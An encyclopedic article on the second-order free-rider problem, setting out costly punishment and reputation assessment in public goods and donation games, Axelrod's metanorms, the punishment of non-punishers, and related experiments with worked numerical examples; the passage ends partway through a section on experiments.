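# The Second-Order Free-Rider Problem in Costly Punishment and Costly Assessment

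## Why punishing and judging others is a public good

The second-order free-rider problem is the difficulty groups have in getting anyone to help enforce cooperation. Many things people need from one another, such as a clean canal or a lake with fish left in it, are public goods: the group cannot feasibly keep any member from enjoying them, including members who did nothing to provide them. A person who takes that benefit without cooperating is a first-order free rider, or defector. Groups can discourage defectors by punishing them, or by refusing help to people with a bad reputation. Both methods require somebody to give up time, effort or goodwill, but everyone benefits from the better conduct that results, so enforcement is itself a public good. A second-order free rider leaves enforcement to others, whether or not that person cooperates otherwise. Economists, sociologists and evolutionary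 biologists have all worked on the problem, because any explanation of cooperation that relies on punishment must also explain why people punish.

### Four costs on one water supply

Water theft in irrigation cooperatives is a simple example of the problem. In *Cooperation Against Theft*, Mattoussi and Seabright (2009) studied Tunisian cooperatives whose members could steal water by tampering with their meters. Members were jointly liable for the cooperative's total water use, so each theft cost honest members money and gave them a reason to monitor their neighbours. But a farmer who monitored others bore the full cost of doing so. Theft was more common where monitoring was expensive and in larger cooperatives, where free riding was easier. Because cooperatives choose their size and rules partly in response to theft, Mattoussi and Seabright had to use statistical proxies for monitoring costs,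 and the causal interpretation depends on the quality of those proxies.

Preventing water theft in an irrigation system involves four separate costs. One is the cost of observing, which depends heavily on the system's layout. Where farmers take water in turns, the next in line is already waiting at the gate and will notice if the farmer before runs over time. In a large system, nobody is placed to see this. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a chapter that FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, hosts online, cites a Philippine study in which 80 per cent of irrigation systems under 50 hectares had no formal guards, compared with 30 per cent of those over 100 hectares.

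Judging takes effort of its own, because the observer has to decide whether the act was an offence. A farmer who opens a gate at the wrong hour may be stealing water or making up a turn lost to a broken pump. A farmer who blocks a neighbour's flow may be bullying them or enforcing the rules against a known thief. Telling these cases apart takes memory and some knowledge of everyone's record.

Someone must then tell the others about the violation. As the FAO chapter points out, a witness may fear the anger of the accused and cannot be sure that any punishment will follow, so they may not report it. Finally, sanctioning takes effort and starts quarrels. Gossip is also a form of sanctioning. Salmon fishermen in Teelin Bay, Ireland, keep to a rota for the best fishing spots, and people gossip in pubs and at home about those who break it. That seems to be enough to stop them from doing it again,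 but it leaves open who has a reason to start the gossip.

Each activity benefits people who did not contribute to it. A farmer who slept all night gets the same flow of water in the morning as the neighbour who stayed up to watch the gate. The problem is worst for information, which is costly to collect but costs almost nothing to copy. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) builds its model of reputation on this contrast. A person can also bear only some of the four costs. For example, a witness who sees the theft and keeps quiet has borne the cost of observing but given the group nothing.

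### From Olson to Oliver

The modern discussion starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act in their common interest without a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed. For example, an arts fund prints the names of its donors, and strikers threaten to ostracise strikebreakers. Olson explained how such an incentive changes the recipient's decision, but he did not ask why anyone would supply it.

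Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, took up that question. Suppose that *G(k)* is what the supplier gains when *k* other people cooperate, that *p(k)* is the probability of that number cooperating without the incentive and *p′(k)* the probability with it, and that supplying the incentive costs *U*. Supplying it is rational when

Σ *G(k)·p′(k)* − Σ *G(k)·p(k)* > *U*.

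Under this inequality, a person supplies an incentive only if the extra cooperation is worth more to them than the incentive costs. The inequality does not include the gains to everyone else in the group, so a punishment can go unsupplied even when it is worth far more to the group than it costs. Oliver concluded that using selective incentives is itself a form of collective action, open to free riding like any other.

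Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had made a related point in 1970 and used it to dismiss selective incentives altogether. They argued that if collective action is always irrational, so is bearing the cost of inducing it. Oliver thought this went too far because the two decisions have different costs. Someone who would not find it worthwhile to contribute directly may still find it worthwhile to make a low-cost threat that moves many people. Rewards also go to everyone who cooperates, so they cost more to provide as cooperation spreads, whereas punishments go to those who do not, so their cost falls and reaches zero when everyone cooperates.

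Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation at the second level is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation at the first. On this account, hypocrisy, or pressing others to contribute without contributing oneself, may help collective action get started.

The numbering of the levels is not standard. Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, counts making rules as the second-order dilemma and enforcing them as the third, while most later literature puts monitoring and sanctioning at the second. Ostrom also stresses how poorly the bleakest prediction has held up. If everyone were a rational egoist, nobody would spend anything on enforcement, but subjects in several experiments, including one by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi in 1986, paid to fine people who did not do their share. It is less clear whether people who punish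 can compete successfully with people who do not.

### Two games

Theorists mostly study that question with two games. In the public goods game, each player may contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each and the pot doubles. If everyone contributes everything, 40 tokens become 80 and each player gets 20. If one player keeps the 10 tokens while the other three contribute theirs, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and each share is 15, so the defector ends with 25 tokens and each contributor with 15. Each token contributed returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so a player earns more by keeping it, whatever the others do. In experiments, however, between 40 and 60 per cent of subjects contribute when they play once, Ostrom reports, and over repeated rounds contributions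 fall towards zero without reaching it.

With peer punishment, individuals can pay, after the fact, to reduce the payoff of particular group members. If each of the three contributors spends 1 token to take 3 from the defector, the defector drops from 25 to 16, which is less than the 20 that contributing would have brought, so defection is no longer profitable. If one of the three saves the token, the defector still drops to 19 and the deterrent still works, but the player who held back has 15 tokens while the two punishers have 14 each. That player is a second-order free rider, although they contributed in full. If another player also holds back, only one punisher remains, the defector keeps 22, and defection is profitable again.

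In the donation game, a donor chooses whether to pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. If *c* = 1, *b* = 3, and everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient, each person gains 2 when all help and nothing when all refuse. A single refuser among helpers gains 3. Models usually draw the pairs at random from a large population, so a donor cannot expect the same recipient to return the favour.

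### How a strategy spreads

Evolutionary game theory does not ask what a clever player would choose. It gives each player a fixed strategy and lets the strategies that earn more become more common, either because their bearers leave more offspring or because other people copy them. The usual tool is the replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, write it as

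*dn/dt* = *n*(*P*ₛ − *P*),

where *n* is the share of players who use strategy *S*, *P*ₛ is that strategy's expected payoff and *P* is the average over everyone.

Suppose 90 per cent of the players in the donation game above are helpers and 10 per cent are refusers. A refuser meets a helpful donor nine times in ten and earns 2.7 on average. A helper receives the same but gives up 1 by helping, which leaves 1.7. The average across all players is 1.8, so the refusers' share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (2.7 − 1.8) = 0.09 per unit of time, and the helpers' share shrinks at the same rate. Refusers earn 1 more than helpers however common refusers become, so eventually nobody helps and everybody earns zero.

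A rare strategy invades when it spreads because its payoff is higher than the established strategy's. Refusers invade a population of helpers. A lone helper among refusers loses 1 and gets nothing back, so universal refusal is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can invade it. A rare strategy with the same payoff as the established one does not invade, but its share can still rise by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

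A strategy spreads when its payoff is above average, so a benefit that everyone receives equally doesn't help any strategy spread. If a punisher pays 1 token to raise every group member's payoff by 5, the punisher gains 4 tokens overall, 1 less than a cooperator who doesn't punish.

### Reputation and three assessment rules

In the donation game, indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation through reputation, because people help those who are known to have behaved well towards others. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) distinguishes the two rules this requires. An action rule determines whom a donor helps, and an assessment rule determines whether the observed action earns the donor a good or bad reputation. Discriminators help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. Among discriminators, a known refuser earns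 0 and a helper earns 2, so players no longer gain by refusing.

The three assessment rules that recur in the literature differ only in how they assess behavior toward a recipient with a bad reputation, as the grid of norms in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) shows.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
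| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Under image scoring, a donor who withholds help as a sanction saves *c* but still bears a cost, because refusing damages the donor's own reputation. Other discriminators then refuse to help that donor and get bad reputations themselves, so a single failure to help can set off a run of refusals. This is why image scoring fails to stabilise cooperation once players make mistakes, as *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) recounts. Nakamura and Dieckmann saw the same weakness in their simulations, where the share of discriminators in good standing fell quickly, reputation information harmed the players who used it, and defectors took over.

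Simple standing and stern judging count refusing to help a bad recipient as good conduct, so one justified refusal doesn't set off a run of others. The assessor must therefore know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act. Sanctioning is the costly step in the public goods game with peer punishment, but under these two rules it costs little, and most of the cost comes from observing, judging and telling others. Modellers usually combine those into a single assessment cost, *k*. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* (2020) describes how using reputation to solve one social dilemma creates two more, and second-order free riders can still invade after both of those are solved.

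### Two ways to avoid paying for assessment

In peer punishment, the second-order free rider simply does not punish. Reputation offers two quite different ways out of the cost.

One way to free-ride is to use other people's judgements without paying for them. Sasaki and colleagues distinguish the paying discriminator, who pays the assessment cost, from the evading discriminator, who uses the shared reputations without paying. The two behave identically as donors, so they have the same reputation and receive the same help. If everyone is in good standing, the benefit of receiving help is *b* = 3, the cost of giving it is *c* = 1 and the assessment cost is *k* = 0.5, a paying discriminator nets 1.5 per round and an evading one nets 2. The difference is *k*, so the evader does better however small the assessment cost is.

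People can also free-ride on others' reporting. In *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2018), the recipient decides whether to give up some payoff to make the donor's conduct public, much as a buyer decides whether to take the time to review a seller. A buyer can read other people's reviews without writing any. *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer* (Suzuki and Kimura, 2013) compares observers who do not make such a sacrifice to spread reputations to cooperators who do not punish.

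The other way to avoid the cost of assessment is not to judge at all. An unconditional cooperator helps everybody and contributes nothing to keeping reputations up to date. In the population just described, this player also nets 2. Evading discriminators still refuse to help defectors as long as somebody updates the reputations, so the sanction stays in force while fewer players contribute to it. Unconditional cooperators weaken the sanction itself because they help defectors. Once they make up more than half of a population whose other members are discriminators who bear the assessment cost, a rare defector gets more than 1.5 per round and earns more than those discriminators. Once they make up more than two thirds, the defector earns more than the unconditional cooperators too.

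In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, specialised monitors sell reputations for a fee, so nobody can use them without paying. But players who ignore reputations have no reason to buy them, so they don't pay the fee. A player who finds the price too high can still help everybody or nobody, since neither strategy requires knowing anyone's reputation.

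## How cooperators who never punish displace those who do

### Paying to punish strangers

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment on altruistic punishment whose result much later research tries to explain. Students in Zurich played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 money units each per round. In some rounds they could then see what the others had contributed and punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from its target (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013, *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*).

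Subjects played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. The experimenters formed new groups after every round, so nobody met the same player twice. The review *Punishment* gives a classic definition from biology, in which the offender behaves better towards the punisher afterwards and the punisher makes up what it lost by punishing. The Zurich experiment ruled out this ordinary reason to punish, because a free rider who reformed after a fine would benefit only players other than the punisher.

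Subjects punished anyway, mostly targeting defectors. Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* (2007) summarises this experiment together with one that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000. Without punishment, contributions began at slightly over half of the endowment and declined over repeated rounds. With punishment, they began at close to 60 per cent and rose quickly to almost 100 per cent. Some groups in the 2000 experiment stayed together throughout, which gives players more reason to punish, but contributions also rose among players who kept changing groups. Those players' average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in the rounds without it.

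Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested how far these results generalise. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran the game under 360 conditions, which differed in group size, number of rounds, communication and other features. Each game with punishment had an otherwise identical counterpart without it. Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. A second wave of games showed a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be due to chance.

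These averages combine very different outcomes. In the second wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the most favourable setting and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the least favourable. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could talk to one another. Punishers therefore pay in every setting, but they provide a public good in some and waste money in others.

The work of punishing also falls unevenly. Hetzer and Sornette pooled Fehr and Gächter's two experiments with a third and found that players spent more on punishing someone roughly in proportion to how far that person's contribution fell short of their own. High contributors grouped with low contributors therefore spend the most. In a separate experiment, reported in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, 33 of the 116 subjects who could punish never did. Players who contributed more than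 their co-players' average handed out 1.17 units of punishment per round, compared with 0.47 for those who contributed less. Punishment also becomes rarer as a game goes on. In *Conducting interactive experiments online*, subjects used about 17 per cent of their opportunities to punish in the laboratory and 7 per cent online, and both rates tended to fall over the rounds.

*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* notes that researchers still disagree about why people punish. For an evolutionary account, people's motives matter less than how much they give up to punish, because some regularly give up more than others who get the same benefits.

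### What each player earns

The basic model has three strategies: defectors, cooperators who never punish, and punishers, who contribute and also fine every defector in their group. Suppose a group of *n* players has *x* cooperators, *y* defectors and *z* punishers. Each contribution is *c* and the pot multiplier is *r*. A punisher pays *γ* for each defector punished, and the defector loses *β* to each punisher. The payoffs are then

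defector: *rc*(*x* + *z*)/*n* − *βz*

cooperator: *rc*(*x* + *z*)/*n* − *c*

punisher: *rc*(*x* + *z*)/*n* − *c* − *γy*

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, use the same payoffs but let *r* vary. The first term is the same for everyone, because the pot is shared equally. Subtracting the punisher's payoff from the cooperator's leaves

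*γy*,

the cost of one act of punishment times the number of defectors punished. The fine *β* does not appear in this difference. A harsher fine hurts defectors more, but it does nothing to help a punisher catch up with a cooperator in the same group. The gap closes only if there are no defectors to punish.

A group of five might have one defector, two cooperators and two punishers. Each contribution is 1 and is multiplied by 3. Punishing costs 0.3, and each punisher fines the defector 1. Four players contribute, so the pot grows to 12 and each player's share is 2.4.

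| | Defector | Cooperator | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pot | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Contribution | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cost of punishing | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Fines received | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Punishment works here in the sense that the defector earns the least, but the cooperators earn the most without helping to punish. If one punisher stops punishing, that player's payoff rises from 1.1 to 1.4. The defector is now fined only once and also earns 1.4, so the remaining punisher, still at 1.1, replaces the defector as the lowest earner.

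### Drift, then invasion

Suppose a large population plays this game in random groups of five, and everyone is a punisher. Nobody defects, so nobody pays to punish, and each player earns 3 − 1 = 2. Defectors cannot invade, because a lone defector would receive 2.4 from the pot and lose 4 in fines, ending with −1.6.

A lone cooperator earns 2, the same as each punisher, so only neutral drift can change the two strategies' shares of the population. In a population of *N* players, a single newcomer's strategy has a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over if it earns the same as everyone else's. One cooperator among 99 punishers would therefore have a 1% chance of replacing them all.

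Drift is harmless in itself, since cooperators contribute as much as punishers do. The danger is that it removes the deterrent without anybody's earnings changing. A player who contributes 1 gets back three fifths of it, so contributing costs 0.4 on balance. A defector saves this 0.4 but loses 1 to each punisher among the other four players. If punishers make up a share *p* of the population, the expected fines are 4*p*, so defectors earn more than cooperators when 4*p* is less than 0.4. In this example they can invade once punishers fall below 10 per cent of the population. The general threshold is

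*p* = *c*(1 − *r*/*n*) / [*β*(*n* − 1)].

Doubling the fine would halve the threshold to 5 per cent. The punishers' share would then have to drift lower before defectors could invade, but nothing would keep it above 5 per cent either.

If defectors arrive while punishers are below the threshold, cooperation collapses. Punishers lose more as defectors spread because they have more people to fine. When defectors are a share *d* of the population, a punisher meets 4*d* of them on average and earns 1.2*d* less than a cooperator. The difference is 0.12 when a tenth of the population defects and 0.6 when half does. Punishers disappear, and then cooperators do too, because they now earn 0.4 less than defectors. Eventually everyone defects and earns 0 instead of 2. Sigmund describes the same sequence and points out that the second-order free riders undermine themselves as well as the punishers.

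### Why mistakes matter

The argument from drift has a weakness, because drift has no direction and is very slow in a large population. Punishers could also become more common by chance, and if defection vanished completely, a population of punishers might last a long time.

Defection rarely vanishes completely. People forget to contribute or misunderstand what their share is, and newcomers have not yet learned that defectors are punished. Sigmund notes that even occasional defectors, whom the punishers promptly eliminate, give cooperators an advantage, because cooperators avoid the cost of eliminating them. Cooperators then spread by selection rather than drift, since each failed invasion by defectors leaves punishers slightly worse off than the cooperators they protected.

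Suppose that players who mean to contribute fail to do so 2 per cent of the time. A punisher then meets 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 offenders per game and spends 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024 on fining them. Cooperators make the same mistakes and pay the same fines, so they earn exactly 0.024 more than punishers. Although this difference is small next to earnings of about 2, under the replicator dynamics it reduces the punishers' share from 90 per cent to 10 per cent in about 183 units of time, at which point defectors can invade. If players made mistakes a tenth as often, the decline would take ten times as long.

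Better deterrence doesn't solve this, because a severe fine can discourage people who defect on purpose but doesn't prevent a broken pump or a forgotten payment. Punishers could ignore what look like honest mistakes, but they would then have to spend effort judging cases as well as punishing, and deliberate defectors could claim they had made a mistake.

Once punishers have gone, they cannot easily return. A single punisher in a population of defectors contributes 1, spends 1.2 on punishing four people and gets back 0.6 from the pot, ending with −1.6. Defectors in groups without a punisher earn 0. In a population with only these two strategies, punishers need a share of about 31 per cent before they earn more than defectors. Sigmund calls this situation bistable, meaning that neither strategy can invade the other. An explanation therefore has to cover both how punishers became common and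 what kept them common. Punishment of cooperators who fail to punish, or competition between groups, might provide part of the answer, but the basic model includes neither.

### When people can stay out of the game

In models that Sigmund reviews, cooperation can recover after a collapse because players may opt out of the public goods game for a modest but safe income. When defectors dominate, the game pays badly and most people leave it. The few who remain form small groups, in which cooperators can do better than those who opted out, so cooperation spreads again. Drift among the contributors can then favour punishers as easily as it earlier favoured cooperators who don't punish. Second-order free riders still cause collapses, but these are rare and short, and punishers are common most of the time.

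This result assumes that the people who leave do not affect those who stay. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) drops that assumption. A skilled member who leaves a knowledge-sharing group, for instance, may make everyone who remains worse off. When non-participants harm the public good in the model, punishment survives over a narrower range of pot multipliers. Optional participation therefore helps most when people can leave without harming the public good.

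### Do people fit the three strategies?

The model assumes that everyone who punishes also contributes. Some modellers state this restriction explicitly. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, for example, excludes players who fine defectors without contributing. The restriction seems reasonable, because someone unwilling to contribute to the public good should be equally unwilling to contribute to its enforcement.

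Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, tested whether people who contribute nothing also refuse to punish. They classified about 49 per cent of subjects as conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 27 per cent as free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. The subjects then played a public goods game once, so they could not gain by punishing others into contributing more later. Among those who met someone who had contributed less than they had, 57 per cent of the free riders punished, compared with 44 per cent of the conditional cooperators. Only 46 people were in this position, too few to show that free riders punish more often than conditional cooperators, or even as often. But the result does contradict the prediction that free riders would not punish at all.

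The free riders also contributed nearly as much as the conditional cooperators when they could be fined, so they behaved like the model's punishers. More people may therefore share the cost of enforcement than the model implies, but a free rider who pays to punish still earns less than one who contributes the same amount but doesn't punish.

An experiment with successive "generations" of players gives more direct evidence on whether punishment dies out. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten undergraduates play ten rounds each. One version passed written advice from each group to the next, and another brought some participants back to play with newcomers. Groups became better at coordinating punishment of defectors over the generations, and the predicted displacement did not occur. However, the setting differed from the model in ways that favoured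 punishers. Players could send messages, and the effect of punishment depended on how many people joined in. They could also learn from advice about what was good for the group, whereas players in the model copy only those who earn more.

### Returns that depend on who contributes

The multiplier in the basic model is fixed, so the tenth contribution is worth as much as the first. In many joint projects, later contributions are worth more or less than earlier ones. A larger workshop may produce each item more cheaply, while an extra worker may add little to a canal that is already clean. In July 2026 Wang and colleagues analysed what happens to punishers when the return depends on the mix of strategies in the group.

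In Wang and colleagues' model, a finite population of *N* players forms random groups of *n*. Players tend to copy others who earn more, though payoffs only weakly influence whom they copy, and they rarely switch strategy at random. How common each strategy is in the long run depends on only two values of the multiplier, its value when everyone in the group is a cooperator and its value when everyone is a punisher, because the returns in mixed groups cancel out of the calculation.

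When the return depends only on how many people contribute, these two values are equal. Call this common value *R*. Cooperators then make up more than a third of the population in the long run, which is their share if payoffs have no influence, when

*R* > *n*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*).

Punishers exceed a third when

*R* > *n*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*) − (*β* − *γ*)*Nn*(*n* − 1)/[2*c*(*N* − *n*)].

The punishers' threshold is lower than the cooperators' whenever the fine exceeds the cost of imposing it. The simulations used a population (*N*) of 100, groups (*n*) of 5, a contribution of 1, a fine of 0.1 and a punishment cost of 0.01, so cooperators need a multiplier above 5.21 and punishers need one above 4.26. At the cooperators' threshold there is no longer a dilemma, because in a group of five a multiplier above 5 returns more than one unit to a player for each unit contributed. Punishers can succeed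 at multipliers below 5, where players still lose by contributing, although at the punishers' threshold a contributor already recovers 85 per cent of each contribution.

Wang and colleagues also found that, with returns of this kind, punishers are always more common than cooperators in the long run. This is compatible with the collapse described above, in which cooperators always earn at least as much as punishers, because players in this model change strategy at random so rarely that the population never contains more than two strategies at once. When it contains only punishers and cooperators, there are no defectors to punish, so the two earn the same. When it contains only punishers and defectors, punishers can fine the defectors, a protection that cooperators lack. Punishers are more common because they resist defectors better, and they never bear the cost of punishment in a population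 where cooperators avoid it.

Mistakes constantly produce defectors, and when defectors are present, punishers earn less than cooperators who don't punish. A return that depends only on the number of contributors cannot remove this difference, because a punisher and a cooperator each count as one contributor. Replacing one with the other leaves the return unchanged, and the punisher still loses *γ* for every defector. Economies of scale can make contributing more attractive, but they don't give contributors a reason to punish.

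The problem eases if groups of punishers are more productive than groups of cooperators. If these are the only two strategies in the population, the one whose full groups have the higher return has the advantage, and the outcome is no longer left to drift. A sufficiently high return in groups of punishers can offset even a high cost of punishing. Wang and colleagues assume this extra productivity, so whether it exists in a particular case is an empirical question. It might exist, for instance, if the people who enforce the rules also coordinate the work.

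In the worked group of five, a cooperator who starts punishing the one defector pays 0.3. With four contributors, the multiplier would have to rise from 3 to more than 3.375 for that player to come out ahead. The remaining cooperator would gain just as much from the larger pot without paying the 0.3. Punishers could still spread across the population as a whole, because every punisher's group contains at least one punisher, while cooperators often end up in groups with none.

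## Punishing people who do not punish

The obvious way to stop cooperators who do not punish from displacing punishers is to fine those cooperators also. Nobody gains by leaving punishment to others if doing so costs more than punishing. But fining non-punishers is itself a costly public good that people can leave to others, which starts the regress that Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe.

In the group of five, the defector earned 0.4, the two cooperators 1.4 each and the two punishers 1.1 each. If the punishers also fine the cooperators, at the same price per fine, each punisher pays for three fines instead of one and drops to 0.5. Each cooperator loses 2 and drops to −0.6, so punishers now earn the most. But a punisher who fined only the defector would save 0.6 and earn 1.1, while the other punisher stayed at 0.5. Deterring this would take a third level of punishment, which somebody would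 also have to pay for, and so on. Reputation systems face the same regress, because somebody has to check whether the people who should be assessing others are doing so.

### Axelrod's metanorms

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a second norm, or "metanorm", could sustain the first by having people punish anyone who sees an offence and lets it pass. Axelrod tested the idea in a computer simulation, which Galan and Izquierdo later rebuilt and examined in much more detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

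The simulation has 20 players, who take turns choosing whether to defect. A player who defects gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Each of the others will see the defection with probability *S*, which varies at random between 0 and 1. The player knows *S* before deciding. Players differ in boldness, the highest value of *S* at which they still defect, and vengefulness, the probability that they punish a defection they have seen. The punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After four rounds, players who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least that far below leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional random mutations change the copies' traits.

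Axelrod ran this version five times, for 100 generations each. The runs had three quite different outcomes, but he correctly concluded that the norm would usually collapse. He then added the metanorm. If a player ignores a defection, each of the 18 other bystanders notices the omission with probability *S* and may give up 2 points to take 9 from that player. The norm held in all five runs with the metanorm, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

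Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm almost always held, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. The starting conditions did not affect the long-run result, because mutation can eventually carry the population from any state to any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models* notes that the starting point would matter only if there were no mutation.

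The payoffs explain why the norm gives way. Suppose everyone is fully vengeful. A defector gains 3 while everybody else loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. Against that, the defector expects to lose 9 points to each of 19 players with probability *S*, or 171*S* in total, while each of those players expects to spend 2*S* on punishing. Defecting therefore puts a player ahead of the others only if

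4 > 169*S*,

which means that *S* must be below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. The only defections left are ones that hardly anyone will see. A player who happens to see one and ignores it saves 2 points, and expects to lose 9 to each of 18 bystanders with probability *S*, or 162*S*. When *S* is below about 1.2 per cent, ignoring the defection is the cheaper choice. Forgiving players then spread, and because they also overlook other people's failures to punish, forgiving becomes safer still. Boldness rises and the norm collapses.

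Drift also makes the norm less stable. When boldness is very low, whole generations can pass without a defection. Vengefulness then has no effect on anyone's score and can drift downwards, as the share of punishers did in the basic model. With a tenth of Axelrod's mutation rate, the norm collapsed much sooner, because vengefulness had longer to drift between defections. A group that collects money for punishment in advance is less exposed to this drift, since it can see who has not paid even when nobody defects.

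The result also depends on extreme payoffs. In one round, a player can gain at most 3 points by defecting, but can lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo thought it more realistic to cut both the cost and the severity of metanorm punishment to a tenth. They cite Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain to the latecomer. With the smaller payoffs, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover.

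Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, however, made the norm hold in almost every run. With the larger reward, defecting is worthwhile at values of *S* up to 11/169, or about 6.5 per cent, so defections are easier to see, and so are the people who ignore them. A metanorm may therefore work better for rules that people have strong reasons to break. Galan and Izquierdo also tried three other rules for how strategies spread, all of which let successful players leave more copies. Under one of them, which repeatedly picks two players at random and copies the higher scorer, the norm was almost certain to collapse.

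Even the runs in which the norm survives do not resolve the regress, because a single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment. No player can punish defectors while sparing those who fail to punish, so the third-level free rider from the group of five cannot appear. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last without this link.

### A strategy that can stabilise anything

Boyd and Richerson (1992) used mathematical models in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. One possibility is that punishers benefit personally from the cooperation they enforce. Henrich and Boyd report that punishment can then increase from a low level but cannot exceed a modest frequency. Once a few punishers have made a group cooperate, an additional punisher bears the cost of punishing but gains little.

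Boyd and Richerson also considered a "moralistic" strategy, whose players cooperate, punish defectors and punish anyone who fails to punish defectors. They found that this strategy can be evolutionarily stable if being punished lowers a player's payoff enough.

Using the earlier payoffs, suppose a population consists entirely of moralists who play in groups of five, and one player forgets to contribute. The other four should each pay 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on that player. If one of the four does not punish, that player saves 0.3 but loses 3 in fines, 1 from each of the three who did punish, and ends up 2.7 worse off.

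A player who fines defectors but never fines non-punishers still has a tiny advantage over the moralists. In the earlier example, players forgot to contribute 2 per cent of the time, and fining them cost a punisher 0.024 per game. If players also forget to punish 2 per cent of the time, fining non-punishers costs only about 0.0014 per game, because one player must first fail to contribute and another must then fail to punish. Each further level costs even less. Henrich and Boyd build on this point to argue that even a weak tendency to copy the majority could halt the regress.

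The cost of punishing non-punishers stays small only while nearly everyone punishes. In a group with one defector and three cooperators who do not punish, a lone moralist pays 1.2 to fine all four, whereas an ordinary punisher would pay 0.3 to fine only the defector. The stability of moralists once they are common therefore doesn't explain how they became common.

The calculation holds even if the enforced behaviour does nobody any good, which is what the words "or anything else" in the title refer to. Suppose every player must burn a token. A player who refuses saves 1 and loses 4 in fines. A player who burns the token but won't fine a refuser saves 0.3 and loses 3. Everyone would be better off without the rule, but nobody gains by being the first to ignore it or the first to stop enforcing it. The same strategy could sustain ruinous feasts or a duty to avenge insults. Punishing non-punishers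 can thus explain why a norm persists, but not why groups so often enforce norms that help them.

### Whether people do it

The moralists' strategy works only if people who fail to punish reliably end up worse off than those who punish. Several laboratory experiments have tested whether people punish non-punishers enough to make this happen.

Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, ran three experiments in which people played a cooperative game and could punish and reward one another, including for how they had used earlier punishments and rewards. Participants supported those who had rewarded cooperators, either by rewarding them or by punishing people who had not given rewards. But they neither rewarded people who had punished defectors nor punished people who had not. They also did not approve of punishers any more than of non-punishers, even when the non-punishers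 were clearly unwilling to use either rewards or punishments to support cooperation. This suggests that the regress may be easier to stop when groups enforce cooperation with rewards, although, as Oliver pointed out, rewards cost more as more people cooperate.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, found some punishment of non-punishers. In their experiment, 120 students in Rennes played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 20 periods. Each player received 20 tokens per period, and each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member of the group. Players then saw the contributions and could assign punishment points, each of which cost the recipient a tenth of their earnings from the game that period. The Baseline treatment had only this one round of punishment. Three other treatments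 added a second round and differed only in what players knew about the first, and a final treatment had five rounds.

| Treatment | What players learned about earlier punishment | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no further round | 15.49 |
| No Revenge | who had punished the other members, but not who had punished them | 16.17 |
| Full Information | who had punished whom | 10.59 |
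| Revenge Only | who had punished them, but nothing about the others | 7.21 |
| Six-stage | who had punished whom, over five rounds | 9.93 |

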